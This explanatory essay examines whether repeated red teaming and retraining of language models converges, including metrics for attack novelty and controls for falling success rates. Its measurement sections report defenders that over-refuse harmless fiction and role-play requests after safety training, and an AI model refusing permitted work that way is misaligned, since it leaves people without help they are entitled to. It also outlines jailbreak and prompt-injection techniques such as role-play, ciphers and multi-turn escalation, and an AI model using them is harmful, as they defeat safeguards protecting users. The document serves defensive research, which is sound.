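# Does repeated red teaming keep finding new attacks? Rounds of adversarial testing and retraining, and their diminishing returns

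## The loop of attacking and retraining, and what it assumes

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. The term began in military war games and later spread to cybersecurity. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 unless they had worked in one of those two fields. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

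The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A team testing a language model might look for abusive replies, dangerous instructions, or obedience to a command hidden in a web page. Some teams stop once they have a list of weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes the repair in its definition, so red teamers probe the model for harmful outputs and developers then update it to avoid them. Repeating those two steps gives a loop, and it is an open question whether the loop keeps finding new kinds of failure or eventually stops finding them.

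Many organisations never start a loop of attacking and retraining. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), eleven participants said red teaming began only after the engineers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release, when any finding may mean expensive rework.

### One round, step by step

A *round* is one cycle of attacking the model, verifying which attacks worked, retraining the model on them, and returning the retrained model to the attackers. The *attacker* is whoever or whatever writes the attacks, and the *defender* is the model under attack.

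Suppose developers train a filter to mark chat messages as safe or offensive, using comments in which most of the offensive ones contain swear words. In the first round, they ask people to write insults that the filter will pass, and the writers find that a compliment with a "not" in it gets through. Such a gap arises because negation is relatively infrequent in ordinary text, so a system that ignores it does only slightly worse during training, as Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*.

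A second person then reads each message that got through and throws out any that are not insulting. The developers retrain the filter on its original comments plus the verified insults. They also mix in plenty of harmless messages, because otherwise the filter might learn to block every sentence containing "not". They then put the new filter in place, and the writers try again.

Each message in this story is one failing input. "Insults by negation" is a *failure mode*, a kind of failure that many inputs share. The *strategy* is the writer's approach, whatever the wording, and here the writer denies someone a virtue. *Coverage* is the share of known strategies or failure modes that the attacks have reached.

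The same procedure has a compact formal statement in *ReSI* (2026), a scheme for automating the whole cycle. In simplified notation, a set of red-teaming methods attacks the current model in round $t$ and leaves a log $L_t$, each entry of which pairs an attack $x$ with a response $y$. The developers keep the successful attacks,

$$A_t = \{(x, y) \in L_t : J(x, y) = 1\},$$

and use them to guide the next safety training. The function $J$, which is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise, stands for the *judge*, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a good deal hangs on it. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate attacks on a five-point scale, agreement with each other and with the original attacker came to 0.32 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect; with a plain yes or no it rose to 0.49. The *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce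 the failure sought, inherits whatever error the judge makes. Where people attack a classifier such as the filter, the usual name for it is the fooling rate.

Retraining normally uses the data from all rounds so far. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained each new version of an offensive-language classifier on the original data and every earlier round. Researchers call a model that is retrained between rounds a *dynamic* model in the loop, and one that stays unchanged while people keep attacking it a *static* one. In both cases, asking people for examples that the model gets wrong and people get right is called *adversarial data collection*.

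The attackers may be crowdworkers, experts or another model. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who produced 38,961 attacks. Roughly 50 people produced about 80 percent of those, and some workers repeatedly filled in a single template. Nobody in the crowd attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. Staff who tried the models informally also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, and the crowd's data contained no attacks of this kind.

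*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Microsoft, 2024) describes a repeated five-stage cycle for Microsoft's small Phi-3 language models. Microsoft assembled safety data, trained the models, ran standard tests, gave promising versions to an independent team of expert red teamers, and turned their findings into the next batch of data. The red team posed both as ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly and as somewhat more skilled adversaries who use encodings, published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and conversations that escalate gradually.

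A trained attacker model can search at a scale that people cannot. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one aimed at a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The attacker learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that worked. Before committing to an attack, it could test a draft in a simulator, see a trace of how the defender would reason and act, and revise the draft. OpenAI reported that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The company retrained the agent against newly discovered attacks and shipped the updated version to all users. Training an attacker and a defender in alternation is called *co-training*.

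### From programming contests to language models

The loop descends from a contest in secure programming. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed the contest, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, because they thought existing security contests rewarded breaking systems and neglected building them. It had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first built a program to a specification, such as a cash machine that talks to a bank. Rival teams then submitted test cases to expose defects, which an automatic judge checked. For an ordinary bug, the judge accepted a test only if a reference program passed it and the target program failed it. Finally, the builders repaired their code, and when one repair cured several failing tests, those tests counted as a single defect. In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests. The judge rejected 15,314, and builders resolved 2,252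 of the rest with 375 fixes, or about six tests per fix. Counting defects this way gave the organisers a workable measure of how many kinds of failure there were, because each fix changed an identifiable piece of code, whereas retraining a neural network doesn't produce separate fixes that can be counted so easily.

In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues adapted the contest to language, replacing the repair phase with a scoring phase. Their breakers wrote minimal pairs, two sentences with one specific difference, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. Dinan and colleagues brought repair back in the form of retraining, used crowdworkers as the breakers, and repeated the sequence. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a public platform for doing this across several language tasks. Ganguli and colleagues applied the method to general-purpose assistants,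 where an attack can aim at almost any kind of bad reply. Models have since become attackers too. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's researchers trained an attacker by self-play, in contests between models, and used it to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks including prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads.

### The argument in five premises

Practice has run ahead of theory here. AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", in the words of *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), where the main aim of existing practice appears as coverage of the system's whole "harm surface". The case for running round after round therefore has to be pieced together. If the loop is to end in a model with no failures left that matter, five things must hold:

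1. Later rounds bring failures of a different kind from earlier ones.
2. Retraining removes the kind of failure as well as the collected examples.
3. The repair lasts through later training.
4. The attackers can find what remains.
5. The supply of kinds runs out, or what is left is too rare or too costly to find to matter.

For the filter, premise 1 holds if the writers switch from negation to sarcasm once negation stops working, and fails if they keep sending negated insults in new wording. Premise 2 fails if the filter blocks the compliments it saw in training but lets new ones through. Premise 3 fails if training on sarcasm in round three makes the filter miss the attacks it learned to block in round one, which researchers call *forgetting*. Premise 4 fails if some insults work only in a dialect that none of the writers speak. It can also fail if a trained attacker settles on a few reliable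 tricks, which is known as *narrowing*. Premise 5 fails if people can always invent another way to be rude with about the same effort.

Some bookkeeping makes the dependence plain. Let $K_t$ be the number of failure modes open in the model at the start of round $t$. Retraining closes $r_t$ of them, and $b_t$ others come back or arrive as side effects of the repair:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t - r_t + b_t$$

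*Convergence* means that further rounds yield no new failure modes, or none that an attacker has the budget to find. It requires $K_t$ to fall to zero, or to a remainder beyond any plausible attacker's budget, and stay there. If premise 1 fails, the loop closes one kind of failure and leaves the others in place. If premise 2 fails, $r_t$ is zero from the start. If premise 3 fails, $b_t$ can keep pace with $r_t$, and the developers make no net progress. If premise 5 fails, the work has no end even if every round succeeds.

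Premise 4 overlaps with premise 1 (attackers who can find everything will bring new kinds of attack), but it is listed separately because its failure looks the same as success to the developers. When attackers run out of ideas, $r_t$ drops to zero while $K_t$ may still be large.

*Diminishing returns* means that each further round finds fewer new failure modes for the same effort. This is a weaker condition than convergence, since yields can shrink for a long time without reaching zero. They can also shrink because the attackers are tired or repetitive.

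The model can improve under much weaker assumptions. It gets better in any round where $r_t$ exceeds $b_t$, provided the closed failures matter as much as the new ones, whether or not the list of failures ever ends. Even a repair that removes only the collected examples has some value. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums far more widely than machine-optimised ones. A model that resists those exact texts is safer against people who copy and paste them.

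Most developers who describe the loop in print claim improvement but not convergence. Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, recommend repeated rounds until a system is "robust to a wide range of attacks". They add that fixes may introduce new risks and that the work will never be complete, and they aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. OpenAI likewise said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. *GPT-Red* is more optimistic, describing a "flywheel" in which today's attacker makes tomorrow's models more robust, but this is still a claim about improvement. None of these developers relies on the first half of premise 5, and Ganguli and colleagues rejected it for general-purpose models, describing the space of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded". Any hope of convergence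 depends on the second half, about rarity and cost.

### Three uses of the same loop

The number of assumptions a developer needs depends on the loop's purpose. Ganguli and colleagues set out to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs simultaneously, and the same data can serve several purposes. But each purpose has a different standard of success, and people often shift from one standard to another.

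The least demanding use of red teaming is to gather better training data. Ganguli and colleagues used the attacks on one of their models to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used those scores to train safer assistants. For this purpose, the attacks had to be informative and the resulting models had to behave better, but it hardly matters that the crowd missed role-play.

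A loop can also supply a harder test. The contest that Ettinger and colleagues ran did only this, since nobody retrained anything on the breakers' examples. Kiela and colleagues wanted to use the examples from their platform both to evaluate models and to train stronger ones. The two sets need to be kept separate, because a model's success against an attack it has trained on proves little. Dinan and colleagues set aside part of each round for testing. But these examples come from the same writers attacking the same model, so they mostly measure whether retraining also helped with other examples of the kinds already found.

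After several rounds of attacking and retraining, Microsoft's Phi-3 models produced 75 percent less harmful content, on average, on a set of prompts that the red team had used. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the figure is decent evidence that Microsoft fixed what its testers found, but weak evidence about anything they did not try. Later in 2024, the same red team used role-play over several turns to get harmful content from a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in all four languages they tried.

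The third use is as evidence that a system is safe. Developers may want to include red-teaming results in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A round in which the attackers find nothing supports that argument only if they would probably have found something had it been there. This is premise 4, and such a round cannot establish it by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. Results also vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds. Ruef and colleagues gave their breakers the full source code and an automatic judge, and still offered "no guarantee" that the breakers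 would find every defect.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines whether an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety at all. It reports that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative evaluation. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had put the worry more bluntly in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), writing that to present red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". Their criticism doesn't rule out using red teaming to find attacks for retraining. A company can retrain on ten thousand successful attacks, ship a better model as a result, and still have no good estimate of how many kinds of attack would work on it.

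## What counts as a new attack

Premise 1 is that later rounds bring failures of a different kind, so testing it requires a rule for telling kinds apart. Researchers use several rules, often without stating which, and whether a batch of attacks looks inventive or repetitive can depend on the rule.

### Six senses of "new"

Suppose the insult "You are not a clever man" got past the chat filter in round one. A writer in round two can depart from it in six ways:

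1. New wording. "Clever is not the word for you" makes the same point in a different sentence.
2. A new example of a known strategy. "You are not a kind man" denies a different virtue.
3. A new combination of known strategies. If misspelt swear words also get through, a writer can put one next to a negated compliment.
4. A new strategy. Sarcastic praise contains no "not" and no swear word.
5. A new category of harm. A message that gives out someone's home address isn't an insult at all.
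6. A new underlying weakness, meaning a defect in the model that no earlier attack exploited. Perhaps the filter reads only the first fifty words of a message, and anything after them gets through.

Strategies and weaknesses need not match one to one. Negation and sarcasm may both work because the filter scores each word separately. In that case one good repair could stop both, and the writer who turned to sarcasm found a new strategy but no new weakness. A single strategy can also exploit two weaknesses and still work after the developers repair one of them.

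A new weakness adds to $K_t$, the number of failure modes open in the model, but new wording and new examples do not. Combinations are harder to classify. Ten strategies make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so if every combination counts as new, testing could keep producing "new" attacks for years after the ten strategies were used up in three rounds. A sensible compromise is to count a combination only when the model resists each part alone but fails when they are combined, because no single part then explains the failure.

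The number of attacks in a catalogue depends on how similar methods are grouped. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembles 28 jailbreaks, ranging from single mechanisms to combinations of several strategies. Nineteen of them use ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. If all the ciphers count as one strategy, the total falls to ten at most.

### New to whom

An attack can also be new to one party and familiar to another. Automated attackers often keep an archive of what has worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker whose archive has a slot for each pairing of ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack. A prompt that fills an empty slot is new to that archive, even if the trick is already well known on jailbreak forums. An attacker that starts again with an empty archive will rediscover role-play and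 record it as new.

An attack can also be new relative to the defender's training data. Ganguli and colleagues' staff were familiar with role-play, but a model retrained only on their crowd's attacks would have seen no examples of role-play. This comparison matters most for repeated rounds of red teaming and retraining, because retraining can only use what the developers have collected.

Novelty to the whole field is the hardest to establish, because red teams keep many of their findings private. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced red teamers attacking deployed safeguards, through Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reports) and the British and American government AI safety institutes. A company's security staff may already know of such an attack when it is still new to a researcher who reads only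 papers. OpenAI made a claim about the whole field when it said that its browser attacker found strategies missing from outside reports, but that claim can cover only the reports OpenAI had seen.

### Overlap in words

The simplest measures compare texts word by word. BLEU, a score that researchers devised for judging machine translation, gives the overlap between a text $x$ and one or more reference texts:

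$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the $n$-word sequences in $x$ that also occur in a reference, and $B$ is a penalty for being shorter than the reference. Suppose $x$ is "You are not a kind man" and the reference is "You are not a clever man". Five of the six words in $x$ match, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the score is about 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical.

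*Self-BLEU* applies the same score to a whole set of texts. It scores each text as $x$, with all the others as references, and averages the results. A lower average means more varied wording.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used BLEU as a filter, with a threshold of 0.6. Their attacker writes each new prompt by altering an old one, and the filter removed about 24 percent of the altered prompts for being too similar to the old ones. Our pair of insults would pass this filter even though they differ by only one word, because they are short. A one-word change in a long prompt would leave the score close to 1, so the filter would remove it.

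Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used a variant that compared each example with its single nearest neighbour, and they also counted distinct words. These two measures can give opposite results. People attacking a fixed model used slightly more distinct words than people writing with no model to attack (about 4,200 against 4,000), but their examples were slightly more alike (41.9 against 41.2 on a BLEU scale running to 100). Wallace and colleagues say the neighbour comparison works for them because they had hundreds of examples about each passage. When examples are about different passages, much of any difference in wording will come from the subject matter.

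All these scores capture the first sense of "new" but only partly capture the second. For example, a negated compliment can be rewritten using almost none of the original words.

### Distance between embeddings

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. The *mean pairwise distance* is the average cosine distance over all pairs of attacks, and it measures how spread out the set is.

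Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, turned this into a ratio called *attack diversity retention*, which compares an attacker after training with the same attacker before it. For each harmful request $b$ on a test list, the attacker writes eight attacks, which make 28 pairs. Let $d_b(u)$ be the mean distance over those pairs after $u$ training updates. Then

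$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

If the mean distance falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, so the attacker has kept about 63 percent of its original spread. A ratio above 1 means training made the attacks more varied. Tava treats a ratio reliably below 0.75 as a reduction in diversity, and describes this threshold as a convention.

Tava measured distance only between attacks written for the same request. Otherwise, much of the distance would come from differences between the requests, and the same trick used on a forgery request and an arson request would look like two very different attacks.

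An attacker that only learns to write longer attacks will appear to lose variety, because longer attacks tend to have smaller distances between them. Before any training, the shortest third of Tava's pairs had mean distances of about 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third about 0.20 to 0.21. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios in three training runs averaged about 0.70 instead of about 0.62.

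A more basic limit is that the ratio measures how much the attacks in one batch differ from each other, not whether they differ from those in earlier rounds. The only earlier attacks in the formula are those of the untrained attacker. If every writer switches from negation to sarcasm in round two, the batch may be more uniform than before, so the ratio falls even though the defender has never seen the strategy. The ratio can also be high when a varied batch only reuses old strategies.

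### Spread over a grid of strategies

To measure strategies directly, researchers first list them. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sorted attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm by 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells. *Entropy* measures how evenly the attacks fall across the cells. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks in cell $i$, and the grid has $N$ cells, the normalised score is

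$$\frac{H}{\ln N} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

It is 0 when all the attacks fall in one cell and 1 when they are spread evenly over the whole grid.

Attacks spread evenly over 6 of the 120 cells have a normalized entropy of ln 6 / ln 120, or about 0.37, although they reach only 5 percent of the grid. Normalized entropy is also about 0.37 when three quarters of the attacks are in one cell and the rest are spread evenly over the other 119, and these attacks reach every cell. Entropy therefore needs to be reported with coverage, the share of cells reached at all.

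Yu and colleagues report both figures for their own attacker and for an earlier one called MAGIC. Their attacker reached 88 percent of the cells and MAGIC reached 46 percent, but the normalised entropies were nearly the same, at 0.72 and 0.71. Their attacker seems to have put few attacks in most of the cells it reached.

The score also depends on the shape of the grid, because it combines new categories of harm with new strategies. An attacker that applies a single style evenly to all 12 categories fills 12 cells and scores ln 12 / ln 120, or 0.52. An attacker that uses six styles on one category scores only 0.37. Entropy over the styles alone is a better measure of variety in strategy, and the single-style attacker scores 0 on it.

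Scores from different grids aren't comparable either. Six attack strategies used equally often score 0.37 on a grid of 120 cells but 0.86 on a list of eight labels.

### The functional test

Instead of comparing the attacks with each other, one can ask what the retrained model does with them. Under the *functional test*, an attack is new if a model trained on all earlier rounds still fails on it. With $M_t$ for the defender after it has trained on the successful attacks $A_1, \dots, A_t$, and $J$ for the judge as before, an attack $x$ in round $t+1$ is new when

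$$J(x, M_t(x)) = 1.$$

Nobody has to list the possible strategies in advance, or decide whether two attacks use the same one.

Wallace and colleagues ran a loop that provides this test, although they mainly wanted better training data. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a given sentence follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote about 550 sentences a round on ten passages, trying to make the model answer wrongly. Other workers checked the answers, and the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far. In a loop like this, the share of sentences that fool the model is also the rate at which people produce functionally new attacks, because each sentence is tested on a model already trained on the sentences from all earlier rounds.

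A second group attacked a model that the researchers never retrained. The rate at which attackers fooled this model stayed roughly level, while the rate for the retrained model fell. The fixed model is a useful comparison because its attackers could keep reusing a trick that worked.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the defender has trained on a known attack, and someone then changes that attack in one of four ways. The table shows whether the changed attack would likely count as new under each measure.

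| Change | Word overlap | Embedding distance | Grid of harms and styles | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | New | Mostly old | Old | New if the model learned only the wording |
| Translation | New | Depends on the encoder | Old, unless language counts as a style | New if the repair is tied to one language |
| Two old tricks joined | Partly old | In between | Old | New if the model resists only the separate tricks |
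| One trick on a new topic | Partly old | New | New if the topic is in another category of harm | New if the repair is tied to the topic |

Embeddings generally detect paraphrases better than word counts do, but the results depend on the similarity cut-off. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.95, and notes that paraphrases built on one template can fall below that threshold. Detecting translated attacks depends on which languages the encoder learned. Tava used an English-language encoder, which doesn't reliably measure how close a French version is to its original.

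Any scheme that assigns one label to each attack handles combined techniques poorly, because it records a combination as an instance of one of its parts and never as something new. Tava's procedure gives a message that combines several techniques only the label it resembles most. Yu and colleagues require their attacker to declare exactly one style and one category of harm for every attack. A separate classifier agreed with the declared style and category about 95 percent of the time, and they attribute the remaining disagreements largely to attacks that blend two styles or fall between two categories.

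A grid can fill up with attacks on new topics without any new strategy. Samvelyan and colleagues' categories overlap, so a single effective prompt can qualify for several cells. When they switched off the BLEU filter, the attacker reused its best prompts across the archive. Attack success rose from 92 to 99 percent and self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, so many cells held much the same text. The researchers note that such repetition helps find a failure mode that doesn't depend on the category. But a prompt that works almost unchanged in twenty cells probably points to one weakness, which would be counted twenty times if each filled cell were treated as a separate finding.

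In Tava's results, the two measures disagree in the other direction. At the end of training, two of the three runs had nearly identical diversity ratios, 0.64 and 0.62. In the first, 79 percent of the successful attacks used one strategy, presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the other, four strategies each accounted for between 17 and 32 percent. The ratio covers all valid attacks on the test requests, while the strategy labels cover only successful training attacks, so some difference is expected. Still, the ratios alone don't show that one attacker relied mostly on a single strategy and the other on four.

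### Strategies outside the grid

A fixed grid of categories cannot record a strategy that its designers left out. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because they chose the categories in advance and did not change them.

In Yu and colleagues' training, the attacker loses reward if it declares a strategy that isn't on the list, which discourages it from producing attacks that fit no cell. When they later sorted MAGIC's attacks, they excluded any that matched no cell from the count. They call this conservative, but for someone looking for new strategies, the excluded attacks are the ones to read first.

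An "Other" label is useful only if some attacks receive it. Tava gave each attack one of seven strategy labels, or "Other" if its similarity to all seven descriptions was below 0.25. In the periods for which Tava gives a breakdown, all of the more than 6,000 successful attacks received one of the seven strategy labels. The attacker may have used only those strategies, or the threshold may have been so low that almost any text would match one of the descriptions. It is unclear which explanation is right because nobody labelled the attacks by hand.

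Yu and colleagues also tested one of their defenders against a kind of attack outside their grid. By the end of training, their archive of successful attacks covered all 120 cells, but every cell describes a single message. The new attacks came from a separate system that spread its requests over several turns of conversation. Given ten attempts at each of 158 harmful requests, it succeeded on 79 percent, down from 95 percent before training. Training had therefore given the defender some protection against these attacks, but it still failed on most of the requests even though the archive covered the whole grid.

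Developers can add a row or column for the missing strategy, but the measure can't reveal that it is missing. Somebody has to notice by reading attacks or seeing a defender fail unexpectedly. Adding a row or column also changes the scale. An eleventh style would increase the number of cells from 120 to 132, so the same attacks would score slightly lower.

### Dependence on the quality of retraining

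The functional test needs no list of strategies, but its result depends on the defender as much as on the attack. If retraining achieves nothing, every old trick still works and so counts as new. But if the retrained filter blocks almost every message, even a newly invented attack is likely to fail and so not count as new.

Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with retraining falls between these extremes. They generated 15 archives of 100 prompts against a small Llama 2 model and trained it on 12 of them. The success rate of prompts in the other three fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. They then ran the search again against the retrained model, and 39 percent of the resulting prompts succeeded. Those prompts are new under the functional test, although they belong to the same 100 cells.

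The second search may have found strategies that the first one missed, or it may have found the few examples of the old strategies that retraining failed to cover. In the latter case, the attacks would only be new examples of old strategies. The 0.3 percent figure doesn't rule this out, because a held-out set tests typical examples of a strategy, whereas a search looks for the ones the model handles worst.

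An attack may even pass the functional test without changing. Yu and colleagues replayed old attacks from the archive against their final defender, and about 7 percent of those saved a third of the way through training still succeeded. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, and a model may also lose a defence it once had, but neither makes an old attack new. Testers can remove exact repeats by searching the archive, but reworded repeats are harder to catch.

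Before counting a successful attack as new, testers can run a control by trying fresh examples of the old strategies on the same retrained model. Ideally, they would search for these examples as thoroughly as they searched for the new attack. If the old strategies also succeed, inadequate retraining is the more likely explanation. If the model resists them but still fails on the new attack, there is better reason to think that the attack differs in kind.

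Testers could also borrow the counting rule from Ruef and colleagues' programming contest, which counted failing tests as one defect if a single repair fixed them all. They would retrain a copy of the model on one group of attacks and see which other attacks stopped working. This comes closer than any of the diversity scores to counting underlying weaknesses, but it requires a training run for every group. Testers would also need to check how the copy responds to harmless messages, because a copy that had simply become more cautious would block unrelated attacks, and these would be miscounted as one weakness.

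## What a falling success rate can show

Suppose people attack the chat filter for five rounds, and the share of insults that get through falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. Retraining may have made the filter sturdier, but the rate would also fall if the attackers were tired or repeating themselves, if the judge failed to recognise new kinds of insult, or if the filter had started blocking more messages of every sort. Several of these can happen at once, and each needs its own control.

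### Controls for the rival explanations

Developers can check whether the model has become harder to attack by keeping a copy from the first round and having some of the writers attack it in every round, without telling them which version they face. Wallace and colleagues used this comparison as their static arm. If the success rate falls just as fast against the first-round copy, the writers or the judge must have changed. If it falls only against the retrained model, retraining probably caused the fall, though it may have done so by making the model refuse more.

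A static arm, in which people attack a frozen copy of the model, can miss fatigue caused by discouragement. These attackers keep succeeding, so they have more reason to go on trying than people whose attempts on the retrained model mostly fail. Discouragement then lowers the success rate only against the retrained model, just as a real improvement in the model would. Developers can detect this by having new attackers test the current version alongside the veterans. Newcomers lack practice, so if they do even slightly better, the veterans are probably fatigued. If they do no better, fatigue is a less likely cause, though newcomers from the same background may miss the same attacks as the veterans.

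Automated attackers don't get tired, but they sometimes fail to produce an attack. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write one. If 40 percent of the attacks it did write had succeeded, counting every request as an attempt would have given a success rate of only 6 percent. Because of the refusals, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 to be the attacker. They trained it on single messages but used it in conversations of up to ten turns, where it sometimes drifted from its objective or refused to continue. Anyone using an automated attacker therefore has to check how many of its attempts were actually attacks.

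The judge needs checking in every round because both the model and the attacks change between rounds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels and found that a judge that scores well on ordinary harmful text can become unreliable when the model or the attacks change. People can check the judge by re-judging a random sample from each round, including attacks it marked as failures. Rereading only the marked successes would reveal false alarms but not missed successes. Suppose the judge marks 50 of 1,000 attacks as successes, and people reread 200 of the other 950 and find 10 that worked. That suggests the judge missed about 48 successes, so the true rate is nearly 10 percent instead of 5.

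Testing a model on harmless prompts shows whether it is refusing more of everything. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on adversarial prompts alone, and its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5 percent to between 32 and 36 percent, depending on how they chose the training prompts. Its refusals of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks rose from 20–22 percent to 74–84 percent. A control version, fine-tuned without the adversarial data, refused only 0.2 percentage points more of the plain prompts than the original model did, so the adversarial data caused nearly all of the rise on those prompts.

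The harmless test set should therefore include prompts that resemble the attacks. In *CHASE* (2026), which describes training an attacker and a defender together, the defender refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, the same framings its attacker had settled on. The researchers regard these refusals as a trade-off for the defender's strength, since so many jailbreaks use such framings. The refusals still make the model less useful to anyone who wants help with a crime novel, and a falling success rate doesn't show this.

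### Successes per attempt, per hour and per new kind

Even when the controls confirm that the model is sturdier, attackers may still be finding new kinds of failure as easily as before. Successes per attempt, successes per hour and new kinds per success can all move separately, as in this invented example:

| Round | Attempts | Hours | Successes | New kinds | Successes per attempt | Successes per hour | New kinds per success |
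|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 20 | 40% | 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10 | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 25 | 100 | 5 | 10% | 4 | 5% |

Perhaps the writers began drafting their insults with a language model after the first round, so they could make more attempts per hour. Successes per attempt fall by three quarters, but the other two rates stay the same. The rate that matters for diminishing returns is their product:

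$$\frac{\text{new kinds}}{\text{hour}} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{hour}} \times \frac{\text{new kinds}}{\text{success}}$$

In every round, testers find 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 new kinds of attack per hour, so each new kind takes five hours of work to find, and returns haven't diminished.

If the writers had instead spent 100 hours on each round, successes per hour would have fallen to 1 by round three, and each new kind of attack would have taken 20 hours to find. Returns would have diminished even though each success was still as likely to be of a new kind.

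The success rate can also stay high while red teamers find almost nothing new. If nobody retrains the model, they can repeat one reliable trick, and the share of successes that use a new kind of attack drops towards zero.

Software testers often track the rate of discovery directly. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping a test campaign when it reaches fewer than 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes. A red team could similarly stop when it finds fewer than a set number of new failure modes per day, once it had defined what counts as a new failure mode.

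### Estimating what nobody has seen

A record of successful attacks can also help estimate the probability of kinds that the attackers haven't found. While working on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the war, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred before (The Fuzzing Book, *When To Stop Fuzzing*). Good published the method in 1953 (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

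Suppose the attackers have $n$ successes belonging to $S$ different kinds. Let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once among the successes, and $f_2$ the number that occur exactly twice. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, we can treat any one success in the collection as if it had come last. It would have been new only if no other success was of the same kind. That is true of a share $f_1/n$ of the successes, so the next success should have about the same chance of being new.

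More exactly, if kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all successes, the average chance that the next draw after $n$ draws is a new kind is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, and the average value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for a rare kind.

*Chao1*, an estimator from ecology, gives the total number of kinds:

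$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The added term estimates $f_0$, the number of unseen kinds. If kind $i$ has an expected count of $\lambda_i$, then for rare kinds $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ average about $\sum e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\sum \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\frac{1}{2}\sum \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the first and third, so $f_0$ is at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. The two are equal when all kinds are equally common. Otherwise Chao1 tends to be too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

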